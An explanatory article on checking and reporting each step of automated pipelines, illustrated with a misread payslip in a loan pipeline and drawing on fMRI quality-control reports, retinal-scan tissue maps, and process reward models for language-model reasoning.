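# Checking Each Step of an Algorithmic Pipeline: Assessment, Reporting and User Correction

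## What does it mean to assess and report each step of a pipeline?

Many automated systems are pipelines, which reach a result through a sequence or graph of steps, each using the output of earlier ones. Software that reads medical scans, for example, may align an image with an earlier one, mark out an organ and then classify the tissue. A language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, may draw up a plan, search for documents, run a calculation and write an answer. A step is one unit of processing with an identifiable input, output and objective. The output a step passes on before the final result is called an intermediate output.

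Step-by-step assessment covers a pipeline's intermediate outputs as well as the final result by which people usually judge it. Each step needs a step objective, which is the stated condition its output must meet, and a step check, which tests whether the output meets it. A program, a model or a person can do the checking. The step report shows a user what the step produced and the result of its check. A user who disagrees with the report needs an interaction channel, which is a way to question the step, change its output or change the model behind it.

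### A loan approved by mistake

A hypothetical lending pipeline has four steps. Software called a payslip reader records the applicant's monthly income from a scanned payslip. A calculator divides monthly debt payments by that income. A rule approves the loan if the ratio is no higher than 36 per cent, and a language model writes the letter. One applicant earns 2,600 a month, but the payslip reader records 3,600. The applicant pays 1,040 a month on debts, so the true ratio is 40 per cent and the lender should refuse the loan.

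| Step | Output in this case | Output with the true income | Right given its input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip reader | Income of 3,600 | Income of 2,600 | No |
| Calculator | 28.9 per cent | 40 per cent | Yes |
| Rule | Approve | Refuse | Yes |
| Letter writer | Approval letter | Refusal letter | Yes |

Only the payslip reader went wrong. Dividing 1,040 by 3,600 gives 28.9 per cent, that figure is below the limit, and the letter states the decision accurately. The three later steps have local correctness, meaning their outputs are right given the input they received, even though that input was wrong.

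Whether the calculator passes its check therefore depends on how its objective is worded. If the objective is "payments divided by recorded income", 28.9 per cent passes. If it is "the applicant's actual debt ratio", the same number fails, but only a checker with access to the true income could tell. Checking the final decision is no substitute for checking each step. Had the payslip reader recorded 2,800, which is also wrong, the ratio would have been 37.1 per cent and the lender would have correctly refused the application. Someone who looked only at decisions would not have learned that the payslip reader makes mistakes.

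In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of error in the written reasoning of language models. They link each step in a solution to its premises, the earlier steps that together suffice to verify it, each of which is necessary. A native error is a step with a fault of its own, such as a miscalculation. An accumulation error is a step that is valid in itself but rests on at least one incorrect premise. By these definitions, the income of 3,600 is a native error, and the ratio, the approval and the letter are accumulation errors.

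The method follows the definitions closely. A language model checks each step in isolation for arithmetic mistakes, then tests the step's logic against only its premises. An algorithm then traces the links back to find sound steps with unsound premises. Mukherjee and colleagues report that using only the premises raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points over a check that gave the model the whole preceding solution. They tested the method on mathematics problems, where the premises are in the text. A payslip is outside the text, so checking the links cannot show that 3,600 should have been 2,600.

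*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for errors in reasoning about sound recordings, uses a different rule for steps that follow a mistake. It counts a step as correct if the step only restates the current position, but as incorrect if the step treats the mistake as fact and uses it to advance the argument. Such an incorrect step normally gets the same error type as the original mistake. Under this rule, the calculator's ratio would be wrong, and the error would be classed as a misreading of income rather than bad arithmetic.

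Both conventions are useful. Someone repairing the pipeline wants to know that the calculator works, so that they don't waste time on it, while someone about to sign the loan needs to know that the 28.9 per cent ratio is wrong. A green tick beside the ratio helps the first person but misleads the second, so the report ought to state separately whether the step worked properly and whether its input was sound.

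Local correctness also delays the discovery of errors. A checker that works forward through a chain of reasoning, comparing each block with what it has already accepted, tends to stop where the error first becomes observable. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the block that introduced the error may come earlier and go unnoticed because it was consistent with everything before it. In the lending case, the first visible sign might be a missed repayment months after the letter.

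### What was produced, whether it was right, and why

A user may want to know what a step produced, whether that output met the objective, or why the model produced it. Each question calls for different evidence. A stored record shows that the payslip reader produced 3,600. Checking whether that figure is right means comparing it with the payslip. Explaining why the model read a 2 as a 3 requires an analysis of the model, and the cause might be a smudge or an unfamiliar typeface.

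Most explainable AI methods address the last of these. One of the best known, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), assigns each input a share of the output. It starts from a baseline case, swaps in the actual values one at a time, and averages the change each value makes over every possible order.

Suppose an analyst applies it to the debt ratio, using as the baseline an applicant with an income of 2,500 and payments of 1,000, a ratio of 40 per cent. Changing the income to 3,600 lowers the ratio by 12.2 points if done before changing the payments and by 12.7 points if done after, so income's share is the average, about −12.5 points. The payments' share is about +1.4 points. Together, the two shares account for the whole difference between 40 and 28.9 per cent. On this explanation, the loan was approved because the applicant's income is high.

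This explanation describes the calculation accurately. But an applicant who really did earn 3,600 and pay 1,040 would receive exactly the same explanation, because SHAP works from the recorded inputs, which are identical for the two applicants. The explanation therefore can't show whether the high salary is real or the result of a misread payslip.

The analyst could instead examine the payslip reader with a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced an image model's output. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) accepts that such techniques work well on individual perception components. The map might well highlight the salary box, but it would presumably look much the same if the reader had got the number right, so the map alone would not reveal the mistake. A person would find the mistake by comparing the highlighted box with the recorded figure,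 and that comparison is a step check.

Another approach is to treat the steps as inputs and use SHAP to estimate how much each contributed to the failure. Zhu and colleagues explain why this does not work. With *n* components, SHAP needs a meaningful performance value for each of the 2ⁿ subsets, but in a chain with strict dependencies most subsets produce no meaningful result. The lending pipeline has 16 subsets, and only the complete one gets from a payslip to a decision letter. Without the payslip reader, for example, there is no income to divide by. An analyst also cannot simply combine separate explanations of the parts, because a saliency map describes pixels, an action log describes events, and the two share no common scale. The argument is conceptual and has not been tested in an experiment, but it is hard to fault for a pipeline as rigid as this one.

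*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed runs of an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini across 50 airline customer-service tasks. Each run produced a trace, an ordered record of the agent's plans, actions and results. GPT-5 read each trace without knowing how the task had ended and marked whether the agent had broken any of six constraints, such as keeping a consistent picture of the current state. The agent lost track of the state in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. Runs with that fault succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73.5 per cent for the others.

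The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict success from the six marks, and applied SHAP to it. SHAP sensibly ranked the faults by how much they mattered across all runs. It did not show what went wrong in any particular run, but the marks on the trace did.

The sample is small, with only 16 runs carrying the state-tracking mark. The published percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, but the paper's tally for the same tasks is 22 and 28. The marks also record which constraint was broken in the run as a whole, which is less specific than identifying a step. Still, the contrast fits the lending example, because a ranking of influences over many cases doesn't show what failed in a particular case.

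### Process-based and outcome-based explanation

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for AI, wrote guidance for organisations that have to explain AI-assisted decisions to the people affected. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that a system is designed and used with good governance, from outcome-based explanations, which clarify the result of a specific decision.

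In the first label, "process" means the organisation's conduct, not the pipeline's processing. If the lender publishes the error rate of its payslip reader and describes how it trains staff, that information is process-based. It is useful, but an error rate of one in a hundred does not show whether the reader misread this payslip. A step report on this application, with its figures of 3,600 and 28.9 per cent, is outcome-based.

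The guidance also lists six types of explanation, some of which fit the questions above better than others. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision. A data explanation covers which data went into it, and the ICO says one purpose is to let people challenge results based on incorrect input. A data explanation would help our applicant more than any account of the reasoning, because the applicant would see the figure of 3,600 and know it is wrong.

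The guidance is more cautious about whether the output was right. Organisations may need to confirm that the outcome meets the criteria they set at the design stage, and they should give assurance that the system operated reliably for the specific decision, though the ICO concedes that they may be unable to guarantee accuracy in individual cases. These tests cover the decision as a whole, so the mistaken loan would pass if the criterion were "no approvals above 36 per cent" and the lender confirmed it from its own records.

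### Observability, predictability and directability

Research on human-robot teams has produced a more practical set of requirements, based on what a person needs to work alongside a machine. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) name three. Observability means that each party makes the relevant aspects of its status, and of its knowledge of the task and surroundings, visible to the other. Predictability means that each party acts regularly enough for the other to rely on its actions when planning. Directability means that each party can direct the other's behaviour and be directed by it.

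Johnson and colleagues argue that designers should aim for enough of each, not the most possible, since too much information can be as much of a problem as too little. To find out how much is enough, they go through a task piece by piece and ask who can perform each piece, how reliably, and who could help. In the loan example, the payslip reader is mostly reliable and a clerk can also read a payslip, so the clerk must be able to see the payslip beside the recorded figure (observability), know when the pipeline will stop for help and when it will carry on to a letter (predictability), and be able to enter 2,600 and have the later steps run again (directability).

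Johnson and colleagues entered a DARPA competition in which operators remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot, and one task was to pick up a hose. The team recorded a successful grasp as a script and played it back automatically. The robot could not verify its own grasp, and the script had removed the operator's chance to do so. After many failures, the team switched to step-by-step playback with a display of the next movement. The operator could now spot a bad grasp in advance but could only abort and write a new script. In the last version, the operator could also modify, repeat or skip a step.

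In the competition's five hose runs, the team used about ten scripts per run, and half of them ran without intervention. The operator paused to check an average of nine times per run and made seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the team recovered every time. These are one team's counts on its own system, and they do not show how much each addition helped. The middle version is the most instructive for step reports, because seeing the fault was of limited use until the operator could act on it.

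### Who can check what

The operator, the developer, the auditor and the person affected all have an interest in the loan. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) divide the groups more finely, using their own example of a loan application. They separate the customer-facing employee who operates the system from the senior staff who decide how the lender will use its output, and they add the people whose data trained the model. They mainly argue that a system can only be interpretable to someone in particular, and that what counts as a good explanation depends on that person's role and goals.

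The operator, here the clerk, may have the payslip to hand and can compare it with the recorded income in seconds, but cannot tell from one application how often the payslip reader makes mistakes. The developer can measure this by running the reader on a large set of payslips with known incomes, but has no particular knowledge of this applicant. An auditor comes later and works from what the lender kept. The auditor can recheck a sample if the lender stored the scans along with the intermediate outputs. With only decisions and ratios, the auditor cannot spot a misread payslip because every record will look consistent.

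The applicant knows the true income better than anyone and can spot the error without technical knowledge, provided the letter includes the figure. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may hesitate to reveal much because applicants could game the system, but telling people what income the lender recorded for them seems to carry little of that risk. However, this applicant has just received a loan and has little reason to complain. Someone whose income the payslip reader had understated would be far more likely to speak up, so applicants' corrections will catch wrongful refusals more often than wrongful approvals.

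The step a person reviews limits the errors they can catch, however competent they are. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a user who approves an AI agent's high-level plan can't catch a wrong value in a single low-level action. For example, a manager may approve a sound plan to "read the payslip, compute the ratio, apply the limit", but that review won't show whether the payslip was misread. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do, such as interpret outputs and intervene, but include little on whether they realistically can at each decision point. A lender that names the clerk as overseer of the payslip reader has to ask whether the clerk sees the scan next to the recorded figure and has time to compare them before the letter goes out.

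## How can the outcome of a single step be judged and reported?

The lender could check the step in several ways, of which having a clerk compare the payslip with the recorded income is probably the most expensive. Cheaper checks use less information. Some need only the step's output, while others need its input, a history of earlier cases or an understanding of what the step is for. The misread payslip is hard for any of them to catch because 3,600 is an ordinary income.

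### Six kinds of step check

A format or range rule checks a step using only its output. The lender might require the income to be a positive number below 50,000, which would catch a blank field, a letter O in place of a zero, or a lost decimal point that turned 2,600.00 into 260,000. The rule would not catch 2,600 misread as 3,600. Rules can catch more errors if the payslip reader records more than the calculator needs. Suppose the payslip also lists deductions of 500 and take-home pay of 2,100. Those add up to 2,600, so a rule that compares the sum with the recorded income would flag 3,600 without anyone looking at the scan, though it would not show which of the three figures was wrong.

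Comparing a reading with the source document also requires the scan. A second program could read the same payslip, and the lender could flag any disagreement. This works if the second program reads 2,600, but both programs may misread the same smudged figure, especially if they run on the same model. A correct reading of a payslip that is forged or a year out of date will also pass this check.

The lender can check a figure against past data from outside the document. If the applicant gave an income of 2,600 on last year's application, 3,600 is a rise of 38 per cent and worth a second look, though a real promotion would trigger the same flag. For a new applicant, the lender can only compare with other people, which is a much weaker check. *Abstract rule generalization for composing novel meaning recruits a frontoparietal control network* (2025) used this kind of check on brain scans, excluding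 blocks that were more than 2.5 standard deviations worse than the group average on measures such as head movement. If the lender's applicants earned 3,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 800, a similar rule would flag incomes below 1,000 or above 5,000, so both 2,600 and 3,600 would pass.

A trained verifier is a model that has learned from examples with known verdicts. The lender would train it on thousands of scans, each with a recorded figure and a label of right or wrong. The verifier would estimate the probability that a new figure matches its scan. It could learn that the payslip reader often confuses 2 and 3 in faint print, even if nobody had thought to write a rule for that error. Its verdicts are less reliable on payslips unlike those in its training set, such as ones from a new payroll company.

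A language model judge needs no labelled examples. The lender gives it the scan, the recorded figure and the written step objective, and asks for a verdict. It may notice faults that nobody listed in advance, such as a payslip that covers two weeks rather than a month. If it gets only "income: 3,600", it has nothing to check the figure against, and even with the scan it may misread the same digit. Such judges can fail when people test them, so the lender needs to compare the model's verdicts with the clerk's before relying on it.

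The clerk can do all of this and can also phone the employer to check the applicant's true income, not just what the document says. But if the clerk phoned about every application, there would be little reason to have a pipeline. In practice the lender would run automated checks on every application and have the clerk review only the cases they flag, so it is important to know how often the automated checks are wrong.

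### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

A check can miss a wrong output or flag a right one. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that it flags. Neither rate means much alone. For example, a check that flags every output has a detection rate of 100 per cent, but its false-alarm rate is also 100 per cent.

Suppose the payslip reader processes 10,000 payslips and misreads 100. A check flags 90 of the misreadings, a detection rate of 90 per cent, and 495 of the 9,900 correct readings, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The clerk now has 585 flagged payslips to open, and only 90 of them, about 15 per cent, contain a mistake. In general, if *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that point to a real error is

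*ed* / (*ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

When errors are rare, the second term makes up most of the denominator, so most alarms are false even if the check is good. The share of false alarms rises as errors become rarer, and the clerk spends more of the day dealing with them as the lender handles more payslips.

A check that gives a probability, such as a trained verifier, lets the lender choose the threshold. Lowering it might raise the detection rate to 95 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 15 per cent. The clerk would then open 1,580 payslips to find 95 misreadings, which is 995 more payslips than before for five more misreadings. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how much a bad loan costs.

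The detection rate is the harder of the two to measure, because the lender has to know about the errors the check missed. If the clerk opens only flagged payslips, nobody finds the ten misreadings that passed. Someone has to read a random sample of the payslips that the check approved, or run the check on a set with known incomes. The set also has to contain many misreadings, because even with 100, a measured rate of 90 per cent is compatible with a true rate between about 83 and 94 per cent.

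### Brain-imaging reports

Functional MRI (FMRI) software has combined automatic checks with human inspection for years. FMRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. A typical pipeline for processing the raw images corrects for head movement, aligns the functional images with a sharper anatomical scan of the same person, aligns that scan with a standard brain called a template, and fits a statistical model that relates the signal at each point to the timing of the task.

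AFNI (Analysis of Functional NeuroImages) is an open-source package for processing FMRI data, and its program afni_proc.py builds the pipeline. Reynolds, Glen and colleagues (2024), in *Processing, evaluating and understanding FMRI data with afni_proc.py*, explain that the program first writes a script with comments on every step and then runs it, so a researcher who left a setting at its default can look up the value. The program keeps many of the intermediate images, and AFNI records in each file's header the command that produced it. A researcher can use this record to find out, for instance, that someone blurred the images by 40 millimetres instead of the intended 4.

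At the end of each run, the program produces a web page about that person's scan. *A Set of FMRI Quality Control Tools in AFNI* (Taylor, Glen and colleagues, 2024) describes the page in detail. The page has a block for each major feature or step, and the main blocks divide the work between software and user roughly as follows.

| Step | What the user sees | Automatic warnings | Left to the eye |
|---|---|---|---|
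| Original scans | Slices of both scans, with their lowest and highest values | Narrow lines of high variance, a sign of a scanner fault; early images taken before the signal settled | Missing parts of the brain, distortion, an upside-down image |
| Alignment | Edges of the anatomical scan drawn over the functional image, then over the template | Left and right swapped between the two scans | Whether internal structures line up |
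| Motion correction | Graphs of head movement, with discarded images marked in red | Too much movement; too many images lost during one type of stimulus | The likely cause, such as yawning or nodding |
| Model fit | Expected response to each stimulus, and a map of how well the model fits | Overlapping model terms; too little data left for the number of terms; weak signal in chosen regions | Whether activity appears where the task should produce it |

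Each automatic warning has one of five levels, from none (green) to severe (bright red), and the most severe warning sets the colour of the warnings label in the page's top menu. Taylor and colleagues stress that the levels are a rough guide to where to look, so a researcher can accept a scan with a severe warning or reject one that is all green.

To align two images, the software moves one around until a score of the match, called the cost function, is as good as possible. Because the software has already used its best measure of alignment to produce the result, that measure is a poor independent check. The search can get stuck on a bad alignment that happens to score well. Taylor and colleagues therefore ask the user to check the alignment by looking at the edges of the fluid-filled spaces, the tissue boundaries and the folds of the brain.

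Other numbers help only a little. The report includes a Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between two outlines as twice the area they share divided by the sum of their areas. In one sample output, the coefficient is 0.92 for the outlines of the brain in the functional and anatomical scans, but two outlines can overlap that well even when the structures inside them are misaligned.

A single alignment score is hard to interpret, so the left-right check compares two. The software aligns the functional image as it is, then flips it and aligns it again. If the flipped image matches better, the labelling is probably wrong. Taylor and colleagues report that the check tends to be highly accurate for human scans and that it has found swapped images in widely used public collections. The user still sees both versions and can confirm the result from the folds of the brain.

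The errors a user can spot also depend on what the report displays. Many researchers blank out everything outside the brain before they look at results, but AFNI leaves it visible. Reynolds and colleagues describe a case in which this revealed a misalignment, because a map of signal quality extended past the brain's outline. The software had removed the skull imprecisely from an anatomical scan with poor contrast, and the researchers fixed the problem and ran the pipeline again. If the area outside the brain had been blanked out, the misalignment would probably have gone unnoticed and skewed the final results.

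The user rates each block good, bad or other, and can add a comment. The software saves both in a file that researchers can search across subjects or share with the data. Buttons above many of the images open the underlying data, so a user who doubts one slice can look at the rest. Another button fills in all the empty ratings with one click and overwrites the existing ones with a double click. This saves time for someone who has already looked at everything. But users can also click it without looking, so a row of "good" ratings does not prove that anyone examined the blocks.

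Taylor and colleagues note that when a project gave several teams public data from eight sites, many of the teams excluded at least a quarter of the subjects from each site. This is a strong argument for looking at the data, but calculating a detection rate would require an independent record of which scans were truly faulty.

### Where software stops and the eye takes over

fMRIPrep, another widely used pipeline, also produces a visual report for each person. Provins, MacNicol and colleagues (2023), in *Quality control in functional MRI studies with MRIQC and fMRIPrep*, set out a protocol in which someone inspects these reports one by one, together with those from MRIQC, a program that measures image quality.

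The reports can reveal serious failures. In *Isolating the sources of pipeline‐variability in group‐level task‐fMRI results*, researchers checked that fMRIPrep had outlined each brain correctly and aligned it with the template. One of the 16 people in one dataset had an anatomical scan with very bright areas, possibly because someone had removed the skull from the image badly before sharing the data. A later correction for uneven brightness removed large parts of the brain from the image, so the outline shrank and the alignment failed. The researchers excluded that person and repeated their analyses.

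Judgments of subtler faults depend more on the rater. For *Caltech Conte Center, a multimodal data resource for exploring social cognition*, three raters each inspected about a third of the fMRIPrep reports and graded them as having major, minor or no obvious issues. They agreed beforehand on what to look for and set their threshold to catch gross errors, not small inaccuracies. Because the reports were split this way, few can have been graded by more than one rater, so the grades do not show whether two raters would have given the same report the same grade.

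Packages also differ in which checks they automate and which they leave to visual inspection. *Demonstrating quality control procedures for fMRI in DPABI* lists the criteria for excluding a participant from a study and marks each as quantitative or qualitative. It classes head movement of more than 3 millimetres or 3 degrees as quantitative and a flipped scan as qualitative, so someone has to spot the flip by eye. AFNI can test for flipped scans automatically.

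Researchers who use the same measure may set different limits. The DPABI criteria exclude people whose average movement between successive images is above 0.2. *Psychedelics align brain activity with context* (2026) describes 0.5 as a common limit for the same measure. A person with an average of 0.3 would fail the first check but pass the second. The stricter limit will catch more spoiled scans but also discard more usable ones, the same trade-off as with the lender's threshold.

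The psychedelics researchers looked for scans with unusual quality measures and then inspected those scans visually. This takes much less work than inspecting every report, but it misses scans that are misaligned but have ordinary quality measures.

### Who has to understand which stage

An FMRI report is written for readers who can recognise the folds of a brain. Most organisations have several kinds of reader and must decide what each needs to understand. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Solutions in Public Healthcare* (Kolyshkina and Simoff, 2021) does this with an interpretability matrix, which is part of CRISP-ML, a method for running machine-learning projects. Each row of the matrix is one of seven project stages, from planning to deployment, and each column is a group of people. Each cell lists what that group must do at that stage to make the finished system understandable enough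 for its purpose. The cell's colour shows whether the group works on the stage directly, joins in occasionally or is only told about progress.

Their example is an Australian workers' compensation insurer that wanted to predict which claims would keep someone on income support for a year or more. The insurer had data on about 20,000 claims. At the planning stage, the project fixed what each group had to understand:

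- Executives and case managers had to know how reliable the data were and be able to judge whether the system's output, a set of plain business rules, made sense.
- The IT team had to confirm that the rules would run on the insurer's systems.
- The business intelligence team had to know how to monitor the model and when to update it.

Before building the final model, the project team ran what was in effect a step check, testing whether the data could support the model. The insurer had required a model that explained at least 70 per cent of the variation in how long claims lasted, but age, injury type and injured body part together explained only 3 to 7 per cent. Four powerful kinds of model also did poorly on the full data, which suggested that the data were at fault. The case managers then proposed adding information, such as delays in reporting an injury and the use of strong opioids, and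 the predictions improved significantly. Without this check, the team might have spent months adjusting a model that could not work.

The matrix describes the stages of building a system, not the steps a finished system takes on each case, so it would not reveal that the insurer had mishandled a particular claim. But it makes people write down the objectives, and who will judge them, before they see any results. A lender could do the same for its pipeline, and might notice at the planning stage that nobody had arranged for the clerk to see the payslip. There is little evidence that the method works. Kolyshkina and Simoff say they have not completed a formal evaluation, but point to successful projects in several industries.

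### A tissue map between the scan and the diagnosis

A step is easier to check when specialists already know how to read its output. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes such a pipeline for optical coherence tomography, which uses reflected light to make a three-dimensional scan of the retina. One neural network turns the scan into a tissue map, giving each point one of 15 labels for anatomy, disease or image faults. A second network uses only this map to suggest one of four referrals, ranging from urgent to observation only. A clinician can therefore inspect the map before deciding whether to accept the suggestion.

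Splitting the task did not make the system less accurate. The split system and a single network that went straight from scan to referral each gave the wrong referral for 5.5 per cent of 997 patients. *iERM* (2023) reports that, in a later system for grading a different retinal condition, marking out the tissue first improved the grading.

The map helped De Fauw and colleagues find a fault when they tried scans from another manufacturer's machine. The error rate on 116 patients rose to 46.6 per cent. The wrong referrals alone did not reveal the cause, but the tissue maps were visibly poor because the first network had treated the unfamiliar appearance of the scans as extra layers of retina. The researchers retrained only that network, using 152 additional scans, and the error rate fell to 3.4 per cent, or 4 of 116 patients. The classifier had been working properly on bad maps, like the calculator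 that was given a wrong income.

The system also has a check that does not need a clinician. It runs five copies of the mapping network, whose maps tend to match where the scan is clear and differ where it is ambiguous. On scans from the new machine, the five maps differed strongly. De Fauw and colleagues suggest that these differences could serve as automatic quality control. This check has the same weakness as having a second program read the payslip, since five networks with the same training can all make the same mistake.

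Such a map might help most in difficult cases. Eight experts with access to all the patient information agreed on only 63.5 per cent of cases, so a clinician cannot easily tell whether a referral is wrong by looking at it. A pocket of fluid with the wrong label may be easier to spot. However, the error rates come from the networks working alone, so they do not show how often a clinician with the map would catch a bad referral. This gap is common in the field. *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* (Chen, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 68 studies of medical-imaging systems that aimed to be transparent, and only three had evaluated the system with its intended users.

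The map can also leave things out. Each point has a single label, and De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not suit diagnoses that depend on information missing from the map. A clinician could then approve a map with no errors and still get a wrong diagnosis.

### Verifiers for steps of reasoning

Researchers have trained verifiers to judge the sentences a language model writes as intermediate outputs when solving a problem. The main choice is what to train the verifiers on.

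An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a solution's final answer is right. To train it, researchers have a model write many solutions to problems with known answers, and a program marks each solution right or wrong by its final answer. A process reward model learns to predict whether the latest step in a solution is right, given the problem and the earlier steps. Its training labels come from people who read the solutions and mark each step, often stopping at the first mistake.

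The training arithmetic can be the same for both. If the label *y* is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the verifier gives a probability *p* of right, the penalty is

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

A verifier that gives 0.9 to something right incurs a loss of about 0.1, while one that gives 0.9 to something wrong incurs a loss of about 2.3. What counts as right depends on whether the label *y* describes the final decision or a single step. When a misread income of 2,800 still led to a correct refusal, a label on the final decision would train the verifier to treat the whole solution as correct. If each step were labelled instead, the income would be marked wrong, provided the person labelling it had the payslip.

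Step labels cost far more than outcome labels, because a person has to read every line. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared training on the two kinds of label, using school-level mathematics. Both produced about the same share of correct final answers, and outcome training needed much less labelling. Their best methods cut the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from a previous best of 14 per cent to 3.4 per cent, but this required either step labels or a verifier that imitated them. Step labels may therefore not be worth the money for someone who only wants the answer, but they matter a great deal to someone who has to report on the steps.

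Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for process reward models on harder problems. They trained one on about 800,000 steps labelled by people. A language model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and a verifier chose one. The process reward model scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. A solution with step scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.2 and 0.9 gets about 0.16, and the step scores show that the third step is responsible. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78 per cent of problems, compared with 72 per cent for the outcome model. Because the two verifiers had different training data, the researchers also ran a smaller experiment with matched data, and the process model did better again.

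Picking the best of many solutions is easier than finding the mistake in one, because a verifier can misjudge several steps and still rank a good solution first. *ProcessBench*, which Zheng, Zhang and colleagues released in December 2024, tests the harder task. It contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, and the verifier must identify the first wrong step in each or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. The first is the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier identifies the right step, which is a stricter version of the detection rate. The second is the share of flawless solutions that it passes, which is 100 per cent minus the false-alarm rate. A verifier that never flags anything scores zero, because it finds no mistakes.

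A process reward model that the benchmark's developers trained on Lightman and colleagues' labels scored 56.5. General language models that were only told to criticise the solution scored higher. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61.9 and its reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues raised the score for trained verifiers to 73.5 with a small model and 78.3 with a large one. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

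The 2025 improvement came mostly from better labels. To avoid paying people to label steps, many researchers had used a model to finish the solution several times from each step, counting the step as right if some of the attempts reached the right answer. This brought back the weakness of outcome training, because it judged a step by what happened later. The labels could be wrong because a capable model can recover from a bad step and a weak one can make mistakes after a good step. Zhang and colleagues kept only the examples on which this method and a language-model judge agreed about where the mistake was.

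Like the premise checks of Mukherjee and colleagues, these verifiers work only from the text, so they would pass a sound calculation based on the misread 3,600.

### When models check their own steps

Newer reasoning models write long solutions in which they try approaches, check some of their own work and backtrack. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this in 1,260 solutions by five models, covering mathematics, science and argument. They split the solutions into about 248,000 steps and had language models label what each step did and which earlier steps it used. In mathematics and science, a language model also judged whether each reasoning step was correct, using only the steps it depended on, as Mukherjee and colleagues had done.

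The reasoning models often checked a step soon after writing it, about 19 times per solution, compared with 6 checks of a complete answer. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the replacement was more likely than the original to be correct (84 per cent against 64 per cent) and to contribute to a correct final answer (20 per cent against 5 per cent). But most of the original steps had already passed the judge. In some of those cases the model may have wrongly flagged a sound step, while in others the step may have been correct in itself but needed replacing because an earlier premise was wrong.

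The models' comments on their own work also gave some indication of whether a step was correct. Steps with favourable comments were correct 78 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for those with uncertain comments and 46 per cent for those with negative ones. Such comments could help determine what a step report shows a person first. They would make a poor check by themselves, since about one in five of the steps that a model approved were wrong and nearly half of those it criticised were right.

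In the reasoning models' solutions, 79.6 per cent of wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought. Another 14.4 per cent led to a wrong final answer, and 6 per cent contributed to a correct one. If a report flagged every wrong step equally, the user would spend most of their time on steps that didn't affect the answer. Marking the wrong steps that the answer depends on would be more useful.

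That finding depends on labelling the links between steps correctly, and the automatic labelling was far from perfect. On solutions that people had labelled from scratch, it scored 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On another 30, where people corrected the model's own labels, it scored 0.87, but that score may be inflated because people editing a draft are likely to let doubtful links stand. A missing link makes a harmful error look harmless, so the true share of unused mistakes may be lower than 79.6 per cent. The finding also concerns models that can follow a dead end and then return to the main line of reasoning. The lending pipeline has no dead ends, so a wrong income always reaches the rule that approves the loan.

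## How do errors pass from step to step, and where should checks go?

If a pipeline has ten steps and each is right 95 per cent of the time, the result is right only about 60 per cent of the time, because 0.95¹⁰ is 0.599. Suppose a check after every step catches and repairs 80 per cent of the errors. Each step is then wrong 1 per cent of the time instead of 5, and the result is right about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰ = 0.904). With *n* steps, an error rate of *e* and a share *r* of errors caught and repaired, the chance of a right result is

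(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ.

Without checks, *r* is zero and the formula reduces to one that *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives by assuming that steps fail independently and that the final answer is correct only if every step is correct. With checks, the formula also assumes that every repair works and that no check flags a correct output. Real pipelines violate all four assumptions, though this doesn't always make their results worse.

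### What breaks the arithmetic

Errors at different steps often have a common cause. If the same 5 per cent of smudged scans spoiled all ten steps, and nothing else went wrong, the result would be right 95 per cent of the time. However, a shared cause can also make a check miss an error, as when two programs misread the same figure in the same way. Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that even a large majority vote can reflect a single mistake if the agents share a wrong source. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models this problem mathematically for verifiers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) corrects errors at every tiny step, but only works if a model is likely to produce the right answer and no wrong answer is more likely. That condition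 is not met when most models misread a smudged payslip as 3,600.

An agent can fail to recover from an error and still complete its task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent traces that contained errors. Agents completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks in which they recovered from none of their errors, and 60.0 per cent of those in which they recovered from all of them. The difference doesn't measure the benefit of recovery, because easier tasks may make both recovery and completion more likely.

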